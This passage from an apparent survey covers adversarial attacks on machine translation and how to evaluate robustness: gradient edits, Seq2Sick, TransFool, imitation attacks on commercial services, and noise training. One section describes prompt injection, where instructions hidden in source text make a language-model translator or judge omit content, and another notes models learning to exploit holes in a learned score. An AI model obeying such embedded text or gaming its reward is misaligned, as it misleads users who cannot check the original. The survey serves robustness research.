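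Search matters more against models that tolerate ordinary noise. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a French–English model trained on scrambled words, keyboard typos and natural errors. It scored between 30.74 and 34.01 on test text with those kinds of noise, 12.05 on a random mixture of letter replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps, and 7.08 on edits chosen using the gradient. Most of the drop came from the unfamiliar noise. A second model, trained on the random mixture itself, scored 32.62 on that mixture and 13.60 against chosen edits of the same four kinds. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of search but overstates it somewhat, because the attack started from text that already contained random edits, so the words were more damaged than in the random test.

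### Removing or inserting a chosen word

An attacker may want to change one word of a translation while the rest looks normal. Removing "not" or "joking" can reverse the meaning of a message without making the output look broken. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed one attack that removes a chosen word from the translation and another that replaces it with a different word.

The method needs only a new loss. The attacker maximises the model's loss on a single word to remove it, or minimises the loss on a new word to insert it. The attacker edits characters, which a model of this kind receives as vectors with a one in the letter's position and zeros elsewhere. Changing "a" to "b" subtracts one in the position of "a" and adds one in that of "b", so the earlier formula reduces to the gradient's entry for "b" minus its entry for "a". Insertions, deletions and swaps amount to several such changes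 at once. The edited word must not be in the model's vocabulary, which rules out edits such as changing "Nacht" ("night") to "nackt" ("naked"), where a different translation would be correct.

With a limit of 20% of the characters in the sentence, removing a word took very few edits:

| Source language | Edits, chosen by gradient | Edits, chosen at random | Queries, by gradient | Queries, at random |
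|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The edit counts cover only attacks that removed the target word, and they include cases in which the rest of the translation also suffered. A stricter measure compares the output with the original translation after replacing the target word with a placeholder. The gradient attack was clearly more successful than random edits on this measure too, but it took about as long to run because computing and sorting gradients adds work.

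Inserting a word was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to replace the target word with the model's own second-ranked choice at that point, or with one ranked lower. The attack succeeded less than a tenth as often with the hundredth-ranked word as with the second. In one German example, changing "Psychotherapeut" (psychotherapist) to "Psy6hothearpeiut" made the model translate it as "psychopath". To turn "competition" into "throwaway", the hundredth-ranked choice, the attack had to change "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which a reader would not take for a typing error.

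### Replacing the whole output

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) sets two more ambitious goals. A non-overlapping attack must change the output word at every position, and a keyword attack must make one or more chosen words appear somewhere in the output.

Both losses use the scores the decoder gives each word before converting them to probabilities. For the non-overlapping attack, the loss at each position is the original word's score minus the highest score of any other word. Once this difference is negative by a set margin, the position stops contributing to the loss, so the attack concentrates on positions it has not yet changed. For a keyword, the loss is the gap between the keyword's score and the highest score of any other word, taken at the position where this gap is smallest, so the attacker does not have to decide in advance where the keyword should go. When there are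 several keywords, the method excludes any position that one of them already occupies, so that two keywords are not pushed toward the same position.

Cheng and colleagues also avoid greedy search, by letting all the source vectors move at once. They add a penalty equal to the sum of the lengths of the movements. This kind of penalty, called group lasso, tends to push most movements to exactly zero, so most words stay the same. A second penalty keeps the moved vectors near those of real words, and after each step the method replaces every vector with the nearest real one. Moving the vectors freely and replacing them with real ones only at the end failed on all 100 sentences in a keyword test on summarisation, because the nearest real words were too far away.

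They tested the attacks on 500 English sentences, averaging 11.5 words, with a recurrent English–German model:

| Goal | Success | Source words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Change every position | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 |

These success rates are less alarming than they look because the changes are large. Inserting three keywords meant replacing almost half of an average sentence. In one example, the goal was to make the model output "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") from a sentence about two men in swimming trunks, but the altered source contained the English word "dog", so "Hund" was a correct translation of that word. The non-overlapping goal is also easier than it sounds, because it compares the outputs position by position, and one extra word at the start of a translation shifts all the others.

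The same attacks worked on summarisation. Changing an average of two or three words in inputs of 30 to 36 words produced a summary with no word in its original position for 84% to 86% of the texts. Attacks that tried to force three chosen keywords into the summary succeeded for only 37% to 43%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are harder to attack than image classifiers, since a reader can see every change and some output sentences seem impossible to force. This is fair for attacks that try to force a particular sentence, but it offers little reassurance about attacks that only need to remove a single "not" from the output.

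They also report that the one-keyword attack succeeded 17% less often against a Transformer, and take this as a sign that Transformers are more robust. But their Transformer used subword tokens and their recurrent network used whole words, so either difference could explain the result. Michel and colleagues varied architecture and vocabulary separately, with mixed results. Unrestricted swaps did slightly less damage to Transformers than to recurrent networks, while swaps between neighbouring words did more, for all three source languages and both kinds of vocabulary.

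### Attacks that read like ordinary text

A person or a simple filter could catch most of the altered sentences so far. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, therefore added fluency and similarity to the attacker's objective, which is to minimise

L_adv + α · L_sim + β · L_LM.

The first term is the average log-probability of the correct translation's tokens. The second is the average distance between each original token and its replacement, and the third is how unlikely the altered sentence is under a language model, averaged over its tokens. The attack measures distances with the language model's vectors, which its designers argue capture meaning better than the translation model's. This choice raised the altered sentences' similarity to the originals from 0.78 to 0.85, on an automatic scale where 1 means the same, with almost no drop in the success rate. As in Seq2Sick,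 each step moves every token's vector and then replaces it with the vector of the nearest real token, which is usually the original one.

An attack counted as successful if it cut a sentence's BLEU score by more than half. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the altered text, so lower perplexity means more fluent text. The results below are for attacks on Marian, a Transformer for English–French translation.

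| Attack | Success | Tokens changed | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69.4% | 13.9% | 0.85 | 182 |
| Nearest-neighbour swaps | 36.5% | 19.2% | 0.82 | 390 |
| Seq2Sick, adapted | 27.0% | 14.0% | 0.75 | 175 |

The success rate was 69% for English–German and 74% for English–Chinese. The Seq2Sick row is a little unfair because the attack was designed to force particular outputs rather than to lower BLEU.

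BLEU makes the attack look more damaging than it is, though. In the English–French experiment, the average relative fall was 57% for BLEU and only 23% for chrF. Some of the fall also occurs because changing the input changes the correct translation. In one example, TransFool changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" in a sentence about a state enlisting 5,000 drivers. A correct French translation would now mention Quebec, and would lose BLEU points because the reference still mentions Oregon. The model also made a real mistake by leaving out the words "the most eager". To separate the two effects, Sadrizadeh and colleagues translated the French back into English and compared the result with the English input, original or altered. Average similarity was 0.81 for the original sentences and 0.73 for the altered ones. So the attack did make the model translate worse, but by much less than the BLEU scores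 suggest.

### Attacking a system from outside

Companies that sell translation usually keep their models secret, so an outside attacker can't compute the gradients. The attacker can instead use a different model's gradients to alter sentences and hope that they also work on the target. Sadrizadeh and colleagues used Marian's gradients to attack mBART50, a multilingual model, and queried mBART50 only to check whether a sentence had succeeded. For English–French, this worked on 70% of sentences with an average of 27 queries, while an earlier black-box attack worked on 56% and needed 1,423 queries. Attacking mBART50 with its own gradients worked less often (61%) but changed less of the text (11% of tokens instead of 17%).

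The altered sentences built against Marian's English–German model also succeeded against its English–French model on 61% of sentences. Sadrizadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that translation models share weaknesses. They may be right, but replacing "Oregon" with "Quebec" changes the correct translation in every language, and substitutions like this would lower even a perfect system's BLEU score.

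An attacker can also train a copy of a model they can't inspect. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, sent ordinary sentences to commercial services and trained their own Transformers on the returned translations. They used about 4.5 million sentences for English–German and estimated that the data cost as little as $10. The copies scored nearly as well as the originals, with 31.5 BLEU against Google's 32.0, 32.4 against Bing's 32.9, and 27.6 against Systran's 27.8. For Nepali–English, the copy of Google's system scored 22.0 and the original 22.1.

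For the attack to transfer, the copy must score as well as the victim and also make similar choices. Wallace and colleagues measured this similarity on their own German–English models by scoring one model's output against another's. Two Transformers trained on the same data from different random starting points scored 62.1 BLEU against each other. Imitations scored 63.2 to 69.7 against their victims, even when the attacker had used a different architecture or different source sentences.

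They then ran the gradient attack on the copies, trying the 50 best-scoring replacements at each position, and sent the results to the real services, where several worked in April 2020. When they changed "it's over 100°F" to "it's over 102°F" in a call for help, Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C instead of about 39°C. Google also translated near-gibberish into a fluent German threat to bomb the country. One phrase, attached to an arbitrary sentence, made Systran produce long repetitions of "see also". Another made Bing leave out both the phrase and everything after it, so that a sentence about a secret code vanished from the translation. These chosen examples prove that such inputs existed, but they don't show how common they were, and the services may have changed in the six years since. Wallace and colleagues also tried a defence in which the service returns slightly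 different translations that mislead anyone training a copy. It made the attacks less successful, but it also made the service slower and its translations somewhat worse.

### Instructions in the source text

An attacker can manipulate a language model's translation without gradients or misspellings by putting instructions in the source text, for instance to leave out the next paragraph. The source text is in the same prompt as the request to translate, so the model may follow such an instruction instead of translating it, as it should. The attacker can be whoever wrote the text, and the person asking for the translation may be unable to read the original and so may not notice the change.

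This is a case of prompt injection, which affects any language model that processes text from outside. Maloyan tested it on models that grade other models' answers, using an evolutionary search that alters and paraphrases the injected text without access to the model's parameters. The attack succeeded in up to 73.8% of attempts against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, while a majority vote among seven different models reduced this to 19.3%. These rates may not apply to translation, which is a different task from grading. But some translation systems, such as the University of Amsterdam's 2026 contest entry, use language models to choose among candidate translations, and an attacker could put an instruction in the source text to influence that choice.

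The usual perturbation sets include neither an added instruction nor the phrase that made Bing drop text, so a certificate for small edits would not cover either.

### Translating programs

Models also translate code between programming languages, and an attacker can change a program's text a great deal without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of 149 papers on the security of AI systems for code, lists both edits among the known ways to fool models that look for security flaws, and reports that such simple changes often make these detectors' accuracy collapse. The detectors are classifiers, so this does not show how badly the same edits would affect a translation model.

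Failure is easier to define for code than for ordinary sentences, since one can run the original program and its translation on the same inputs and compare the results. However, Wu and colleagues note that generated code can pass its functional tests and still be insecure. They also note that translation by language models can remove security flaws from a program or introduce new ones, depending heavily on the language pair.

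## How can one tell that a perturbation has made a translation fail?

When the TransFool attack changed "Oregon" to "Quebec", the translation's score fell partly because the correct translation had changed too. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that the model mistranslated the edited sentence. To tell, one also has to measure how much the edit changed the source, and the automatic scores available for both measurements are sometimes wrong.

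### Damage to the source and damage to the translation

Michel and colleagues turned their criterion, that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation, into a number. Let x be the original source, x′ the altered one, y the reference translation, and f(x) and f(x′) the model's translations. The source similarity s_src(x, x′) runs from 0 for unrelated sentences to 1 for sentences with the same meaning. A target similarity s_tgt compares a translation with the reference on the same scale. The relative target decrease is

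d_tgt = [s_tgt(y, f(x)) − s_tgt(y, f(x′))] / s_tgt(y, f(x)),

or zero if the score does not fall. Dividing by the original score makes language pairs easier to compare, since a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 and one from 0.40 to 0.30 both count as 0.25. The success of the attack is

S = s_src + d_tgt,

and the attack succeeds if S is greater than 1. This is the same as requiring d_tgt to exceed 1 − s_src, so the translation must lose more than the source did. An edit that leaves the source 90% similar and costs the translation 30% of its score has S = 1.2. If an edit leaves the source only 50% similar and costs the translation 40%, S is 0.9, and the drop may simply reflect the new meaning.

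Ideally, people would judge both similarities, but that is slow and expensive, so Michel and colleagues tested which automatic score came closest to human judgement. They took 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences, 300 from each of three attacks, with one, two or three altered words in equal shares. Two of the attacks replace words, one with any word in the vocabulary and the other with one of the ten nearest neighbours. The third swaps adjacent letters inside a word so that the result is not a known word. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled disagreements. The scale had six levels:

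- 0: the sentences have nothing in common, or one of them makes no sense.
- 1: they share a topic but say different things about it.
- 2: they disagree on something important.
- 3: they agree on everything important but not on the details.
- 4: they mean practically the same thing, but some of the wording sounds odd.
- 5: they mean practically the same thing, and both are correctly written.

English speakers rated 1,200 pairs of reference and model translation in the same way.

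The chrF score correlated most closely with the ratings. On the French sentences its correlation was 0.586, compared with 0.440 for METEOR, which also recognises word stems and synonyms, and 0.415 for BLEU. On the English translations the correlations were 0.497 for chrF, 0.478 for METEOR and 0.357 for BLEU, and the gap between chrF and METEOR was not statistically significant. Even chrF is a rough guide, since its correlation of 0.586 means that it accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings, and for letter swaps alone its correlation was only 0.383.

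These results are for the French–English Transformer with subword tokens, using chrF to measure similarity. All figures are multiplied by 100, so an attack succeeds on average if the sum exceeds 100.

| Attack | Source similarity | Relative target decrease | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any replacement word | 72.65 | 25.28 | 97.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour words | 76.54 | 18.63 | 95.2 |
| Letter swaps | 87.99 | 17.85 | 105.8 |

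Only letter swaps did clearly more harm to the translation than to the source, although they harmed the translation least. Unrestricted replacement harmed the translation most, so it would be the best attack if judged by translations alone, but it harmed the source slightly more than the translation. The pattern was the same for the other source languages, architectures and vocabularies. The sum was above 100 for letter swaps in all twelve combinations, but for the two kinds of word replacement in only one case out of 24, where it was 100.5.

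Using chrF favours letter swaps, as Michel and colleagues acknowledge, because a word with two letters swapped keeps many of its character sequences, while a synonym may keep none. When they used METEOR on the source side, nearest-neighbour replacement preserved the source better than letter swaps did for Czech and German, but not for French. They defend chrF by noting that it also agreed best with human judgments on the nearest-neighbour sentences, though the margin was small (0.606 against 0.584 for METEOR).

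For a single sentence, the scores can be badly wrong. One attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which changed the translation from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". Any French reader would still recognise the sentence, but the translation lost the month. The source similarity was only 54, because two typos break up a large share of the character sequences in a short sentence. The target decrease was zero, because the reference began with "This is". Michel and colleagues list the attack as unsuccessful.

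The formula can also make the opposite mistake and count a correct translation as a successful attack. Deleting one letter turns "Le poisson est prêt." ("The fish is ready.") into "Le poison est prêt." ("The poison is ready."). The two source sentences have a chrF similarity of about 0.8. If a model translates both perfectly, the score of the translation against the original reference still falls by about half, and S comes to about 1.3. Michel and colleagues report that 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78, but this pair shows that a chrF above 78 does not guarantee the same meaning. S is therefore more useful for comparing attacks over thousands of sentences than for deciding whether one translation failed.

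### Comparing a model with itself

If the edits are ordinary typos, one can reasonably assume that the meaning has survived and look only at the output. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, define robustness as the ratio of two quality scores over a whole test set:

robustness = quality of f(x′) / quality of f(x),

where both scores use the same references. When quality falls, this is 1 minus the relative decrease. In their hypothetical example, one model drops from 40 BLEU to 38 under noise and another stays at 37. The ratios are 0.95 and 1.00, so the second model is less sensitive, but anyone with noisy text to translate should still choose the first. The ratio therefore means little without the clean score beside it.

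It can, however, reveal differences that clean scores miss. Niu and colleagues compared three ways of splitting words into subword tokens for English–German translation. On clean news, the three models scored between 39.65 and 39.85 BLEU. When each word had a 10% chance of a typo, they kept 74.0%, 80.0% and 83.6% of their quality. But on Reddit comments, neither of the two methods that handled artificial typos better consistently beat the third. A high ratio on synthetic noise therefore doesn't guarantee better translations of real messages.

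Both scores in the ratio need reference translations, which are often unavailable for a new kind of text. Niu and colleagues therefore also measure consistency between the model's two outputs. They compute BLEU with f(x) as the reference for f(x′), then the other way round, and take the harmonic mean so that the order does not matter. Peters and Martins use a simpler version, faux-BLEU, which scores the translation of the noisy text using the translation of the clean text as the reference.

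Niu and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 between consistency and robustness within each language pair, and suggested using consistency as a proxy for robustness when there are no reference translations. Part of this correlation comes from the experiment's design, because the data points include several noise levels and more noise lowers both measures, however they are related at a fixed level. The correlations also describe whole test sets, so they do not show that consistency can identify the individual translations that failed.

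A model's output can stay the same under perturbation and still be wrong. Scrambling the letters within words never changed the output of Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar model, but its Czech translations were too poor to use even on clean text.

Consistency scores can also penalise a model for switching to an equally good paraphrase. This seems to have happened in Peters and Martins' experiment on social media posts and their corrected versions. Judged by faux-BLEU, the small OPUS model handled the noise slightly better than the language model Tower, scoring 86.2 against 85.5 from Spanish to English and 75.4 against 74.6 from German to English. But OPUS had the larger estimated loss of quality, 2.80 points against 1.98 for Spanish and 4.04 against 2.18 for German, so Tower's changes in wording did less harm even though they were at least as extensive.

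Peters and Martins estimated that loss with a learned score for quality estimation, which rates a translation from the source alone, without a reference. Let x_c be the corrected post, y_c its translation, and y_n the translation of the original, noisy post. The measure is

ΔQE = QE(x_c, y_c) − QE(x_c, y_n).

Both terms use the corrected source. If the second term used the noisy post, a model might be scored as faithful for copying a misspelled word into its output. This measure should not penalize a good paraphrase. But ΔQE is a difference, so, like the ratio, it is as small for two equally bad translations as for two good ones. Errors in the learned score also carry over into ΔQE.

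### Edits that should change the translation

All of these measures reward a model for leaving its output unchanged, even when the edit changes the meaning and the output should change too. Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Sometimes We Want Translationese*, give the example of "the man bit the dog". A model that translates this as the more likely "the dog bit the man" is robust to word order but has mistranslated the sentence. They also mention language learners, who may want to see their mistakes reflected in the translation, and poets, who may have chosen an odd word order on purpose.

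To test whether models tend towards robustness or faithfulness, they reordered English sentences by 16 rules and translated them into seven languages with OPUS models. Four rules shuffle or reverse the words without regard to grammar. Eight use parts of speech, for instance by exchanging nouns, and four rearrange the sentence's grammatical tree. No rule adds or removes a word. The robustness score is the average BLEU between the translation of the reordered sentence and the normal reference. The faithfulness score is the average BLEU between that same translation and the reference after the same rule has reordered its words.

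Robustness scores were generally higher than faithfulness scores for all the rules and all seven languages. The models tended to produce something close to a normal sentence regardless of word order, especially when a rule moved only function words such as prepositions and articles. Robustness also correlated with ordinary translation quality, so models tended to undo the reordering in the sentences they translated best.

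The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because reordering a reference does not usually produce a correct translation of the reordered source. For example, "The woman bit the dog" is "Die Frau biss den Hund" in German. Swapping the nouns in English gives "The dog bit the woman", and the correct translation is "Der Hund biss die Frau". Swapping the nouns in the German reference gives "Die Hund biss den Frau", which has the wrong articles, so a perfectly faithful model would lose points against it. For a sentence in reverse order, it is unclear what a correct translation would be. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models normalise odd word order, but it probably makes them look faithful less often than they are.

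A cleaner approach is to make edits whose effect on the translation is known in advance. Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, made four kinds of small change to news sentences and the same changes to the reference translations. They deleted a common adverb, raised a number by between one and five, inserted a common word that fits the context, or changed the gender of a person. The edited sentences are normal and contain no noise. If 43 becomes 45 in the source, the same change should appear in the translation, and the rest of the translation should stay as it was.

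They produced about 10,000 such variants and translated them with a recurrent network and a Transformer, both trained on German–English data from the 2017 translation contest. Ideally, each pair of translations would differ by at most two token edits. Fadaee and Monz called a change major if the translations differed by more than ten edits and the first and last differences were more than ten positions apart. Major changes occurred for 18% of the variants with the recurrent network and 13% with the Transformer. In one example, the model more or less correctly translated a German sentence about a road accident involving a bus with 43 elderly passengers. When 43 was changed to 45, the translation described "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger". In another sentence, deleting "sehr" ("very") before "modest" changed the translation of "erleichtert" from "relieved" to "easier".

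Many changes were harmless paraphrases, so annotators also compared translations for a random sample of 400. They found that the edit, a trivial change of wording, had changed the quality of the translation in 26% of cases for the recurrent network and 19% for the Transformer. These figures include improvements, since the model may have mistranslated the unedited sentence instead. The rate is probably lower now because models have improved a great deal, but a model's resistance to typos doesn't prove this, because the edited sentences contained no typos.

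### Testing for expected relations

Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, is a more general way of using edits with predictable effects. Testers normally compare a program's output with the correct output, which for translation means paying a translator. Metamorphic testing instead checks a relation that should hold between the outputs for several related inputs. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) explains that a violation of this relation indicates an error in at least one of the translations.

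He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, use the relation that similar sentences should have translations with similar grammatical structure. Their method has four steps:

1. Hide one noun or adjective in the source sentence and have BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, suggest words that fit the context. Keep those with the same part of speech.
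2. Translate the original sentence and all the variants.
3. Run a parser on each translation to obtain its grammatical structure.
4. Compare the structures, and report the variants whose translations differ from the original's by more than a set threshold.

Using context in the first step prevents bad replacements. "Fork" and "plate" have similar word vectors, but "He came to a plate in the road" is not a sensible test. Comparing structures instead of text makes the method more tolerant of harmless changes, such as moving "on Friday" from the start of a sentence to the end.

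Google Translate gave correct Chinese for "I live on campus with smart people" and for the same sentence with "cute" instead of "smart", but with "tall" the translation meant "I live on campus, I am tall". By replacing words in this way, He and colleagues found errors for 64 of 200 English sentences with Google and 70 with Bing. About 70% of the top-ranked reports were correct, and a person had to sort out the false alarms. A sentence was counted if any of its many variants was translated badly, so these counts are not error rates.

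Like consistency, the method can miss an error that a system makes every time. He and colleagues describe a father who used Google Translate to read the ticket rules of Zurich Zoo. The German text gave children up to 15 free entry on their birthday, but the translation left out the birthday. If the system also omits that phrase when it translates each variant of the sentence, the structures match and the test finds no error.

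Other relations catch some of the failures that this one misses. The 2023 paper describes a test that inserts an optional phrase and checks that the new translation still contains the structure of the original one. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) reviews several more, including "pathological invariance" testing, which assumes that sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation. That test would catch a model that translates "best" and "better" the same way, which would pass a consistency test. The assumption also has exceptions, since "I love you" is a correct translation of both "Ich liebe dich", which addresses one person, and "Ich liebe euch", which addresses several.

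### Can the scores themselves be fooled?

Learned scores such as COMET avoid some of the weaknesses of word matching. *COMET-poly* (2025) describes the basic quality-estimation model, which converts the source and the translation into vectors and uses a small network to predict a human annotator's rating. It can therefore accept a synonym that BLEU would count as an error. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) notes that COMET consistently agrees with human judgement better than almost any other automatic score, but urges caution in unusual applications where biases from its training might matter. Scoring the output of a model under attack is likely to be one such application, since the resulting broken translations may be rare in the training data.

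*REBEAL* (2026) tests how often a score is higher for a deliberately spoiled translation than for a clean one, for seven ways of spoiling it. Two large learned scores had the lowest average error rates, 8% for xCOMET-XXL and 7% for MetricX-24-XXL. The rate was 15% for both chrF and BERTScore, which compares words by their vectors in a language model. Almost all the errors of chrF and BERTScore came from translations with the wrong names or other entities, where they gave the spoiled version a higher score 98% and 95% of the time, compared with 27% for xCOMET-XXL and 23% for MetricX-24-XXL. The two learned scores were also higher for a translation in the wrong language in 12% and 14% of cases, an error that chrF and BERTScore easily detect.

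These results matter for attacks because an attacker may want the translation to contain a wrong name. The chrF score, which Michel and colleagues found closest to human ratings overall, is nearly useless for detecting wrong names, and the learned scores miss about a quarter of them. Learned scores may be worse than chrF at detecting attacks that make a model copy foreign words into its output.

The problem gets worse when a program searches for inputs or outputs that change a score, because it can exploit the score's errors. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects translations on which MetricX, a learned score, fails, and reports that models trained to maximise a score with such "holes" learn to exploit them instead of translating well. To guard against fluent translations that do not match the source, *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) combines COMET-Kiwi, the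 score that Peters and Martins used for ΔQE, with a second score that compares the meanings of source and translation. On 5,060 translations into four languages, including Basque and Yoruba, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.528. The paper also finds that COMET-Kiwi is poorly calibrated for languages with little training data, so ΔQE is least reliable for the languages in which noise may do the most harm.

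An attack that searches for low scores can exploit a metric's errors by finding inputs whose translations are fine but score badly. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the choice of score. It trained language models to rewrite contest sentences so that they would be hard to translate. A model trained to lower Sentinel, a learned score, achieved the lowest Sentinel score of all, but when NLLB translated its sentences, the average COMET score was 0.66, slightly better than the 0.63 for the original sentences. Models trained on COMET scores did reduce COMET, to between 0.51 and 0.55. This is partly circular, since COMET was used for both training and evaluation, but two other results suggest that the sentences really were harder to translate. Their Sentinel scores also fell, and rewrites tuned against a different translation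 system lowered NLLB's score almost as much as those tuned against NLLB.

Asking a language model to judge translations does not remove the problem. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tests language-model judges against 15 attacks and 8 defences, and reports an example where a tiny change to a text raised its score from 9.3 to 10.0. The study covers judges in general, so its results may not hold exactly for translation. A judge of translations usually reads the source sentence, so it is also exposed to prompt injection.

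### What a sound evaluation should report

An evaluation should first state which edits it allows and how well the model translates clean text. It should then report source similarity and target decrease separately, as Michel and colleagues recommend, because the same S can describe a subtle attack that does modest damage or a crude one that does a lot. It should also report the share of sentences that failed, because an average loss of 5% could mean that every translation got slightly worse or that one in twenty became useless, which is the result an attacker looks for. Comparing the attack with random edits of the same kind and number shows how much the search contributed.

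Detecting a failure requires at least two different types of score, such as chrF and a learned metric, and at least one should not have been used to search for the perturbation. If the scores disagree, someone has to read the translations. Names, numbers and negations need separate checks because an overall score can miss errors in them. For numbers, this can be as simple as checking whether the source figure appears in the translation. Edits that should change the translation need a separate test, with references edited to match, so that a model can't score well by ignoring changes to its input.

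People should also rate a random sample of source pairs and their translations. With 400 sentences, a measured failure rate near 20% is accurate to within about four percentage points at 95% confidence. If the raters find no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or about one sentence in 130. This bound applies only to the kinds of edits in the sample.

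## Does training on perturbed sentences make a translation model robust?

If typos break a translation model because its training text contained few of them, an obvious remedy is to add typos to the source sentences in the training data and keep their translations unchanged. This reliably helps against the kinds of errors used in training. The evidence on other kinds is mixed, and some methods raise scores on noisy text mainly by improving the model's translations in general.

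### Training on artificial typos

Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN, their model that builds each word's vector from its letters, on damaged versions of the TED talks. They applied each type of noise once to the whole training set and kept the result fixed. For mixtures, they picked one type at random for each sentence. These are the BLEU scores for French:

| Training text | Clean | Swap | Fully random | Keyboard typo | Natural |
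|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Fully random | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typo | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Fully random, keyboard and natural | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Each model performed well on the kind of noise it was trained on and badly on most others. Training on full scrambling also helped with swaps, which are a mild form of it. But no French model trained only on synthetic noise scored above 18.71 BLEU on natural errors, barely more than the 17.42 of the model trained without noise. The model trained on a mixture of all three kinds of noise had the best average score, but lost 5.57 BLEU on clean text.

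CharCNN's pattern detectors respond to letter order, so it isn't obvious how the model could learn to handle scrambled words. Belinkov and Bisk examined the weights of its 1,000 detectors, each of which spans six letters. After training on scrambled words, the weights were nearly equal across the six positions. Equal weights compute an average, so the model had more or less learned the order-free representation that meanChar, their other model, has by design. Only meanChar's representation is guaranteed to stay the same when letters are reordered, though, because CharCNN's nearly equal weights still make its output depend somewhat on order.

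The model trained on natural errors did worse on clean French than on misspelled French, probably because Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word they had a misspelling for. These words made up about 40% of the training text, so the model hardly ever saw them spelled correctly.

The model's good score on natural errors may also overstate what it learned. The training and test misspellings came from the same table, which has fewer than three per word on average, so the model had probably seen many of the test misspellings in training. Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge the overlap and report that it did not lower the share of unseen words in the test text.

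The same doubt applies to a larger experiment. In *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Passban, Saladi and Liu (2020) took Transformers already trained on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and trained them further with one misspelled word in half of the sentences. When they misspelled 30% of the words in the German test text, an ordinary subword model scored 11.48 and the further-trained model scored 27.51, close to its 28.46 on clean text. From English to German, the score rose from 11.89 to 21.84.

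They took their misspellings from Belinkov and Bisk's published lists. The German list covers 1,344 words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, or about 3,360 in total. Spread evenly over 2.25 million altered sentences, each misspelling would occur about 670 times in training. A model can learn a string that occurs that often as it learns any other word, so the German result is weak evidence of how the model handles misspellings outside the list.

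### Why did one experiment succeed where another failed?

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by using natural errors only for testing. They trained a Transformer on the same TED talks, with an encoder that reads letters in much the same way as charCNN. Each word in the training text had a 60% chance of staying clean, and a 10% chance each of losing a letter, gaining one, having one replaced, or having two adjacent letters swapped. The noise was new on every pass through the data. For German, the BLEU scores on natural errors were:

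| Test words misspelled | Trained on clean text | Trained with synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

At the highest density, training with synthetic noise recovered half of the lost BLEU points in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute their success to deleting and inserting letters, which Belinkov and Bisk had not tried. But the experiments also differed in the amount of noise, whether it stayed fixed, and the type of network, so comparing the two papers cannot show whether the deletions and insertions were responsible.

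A further set of runs is better evidence because it varied only the training noise. At the highest density of German errors, training on deletions alone raised the score from 12.49 to 17.39, insertions alone raised it to 15.00, and swaps alone raised it to 14.04, while replaced letters alone lowered it to 11.99. So swaps and replaced letters, the kinds of noise closest to Belinkov and Bisk's, did little here too, although the noise was mild and changed on every pass. Leaving deletions out of the full mixture cut the score from 23.34 to 14.96, while leaving out swaps cut it only to 23.07.

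Nobody ran the most direct test, which would be to train on swaps and replaced letters alone. A large gain from that pair seems unlikely, since adding insertions to it produced only 14.96. Deletion therefore probably accounts for most of the difference on natural errors. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deleted and inserted letters change the distances between the other letters, which forces the encoder to rely less on exact positions. A simpler reason may be that people often leave letters out, as they did in a third of the German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined by hand.

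The amount of training noise is the more likely explanation for the difference on clean text. Karpukhin and colleagues' models, trained on mostly clean words, lost at most 0.67 BLEU on clean text, while charCNN lost about four points after training on keyboard typos in every word.

Deletion does not help much with real messages. The method gained only 0.22 BLEU in German when 2.4% of the words were misspelled, which is about the rate of spelling errors in the English Reddit comments that Michel and Neubig collected. When Karpukhin and colleagues tested their method on those comments, BLEU fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English-to-French translation and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French-to-English. They also point out that many informal spellings, such as "catho" for "catholique", are too far from the standard form for random single-letter edits to imitate.

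### Training on what people write

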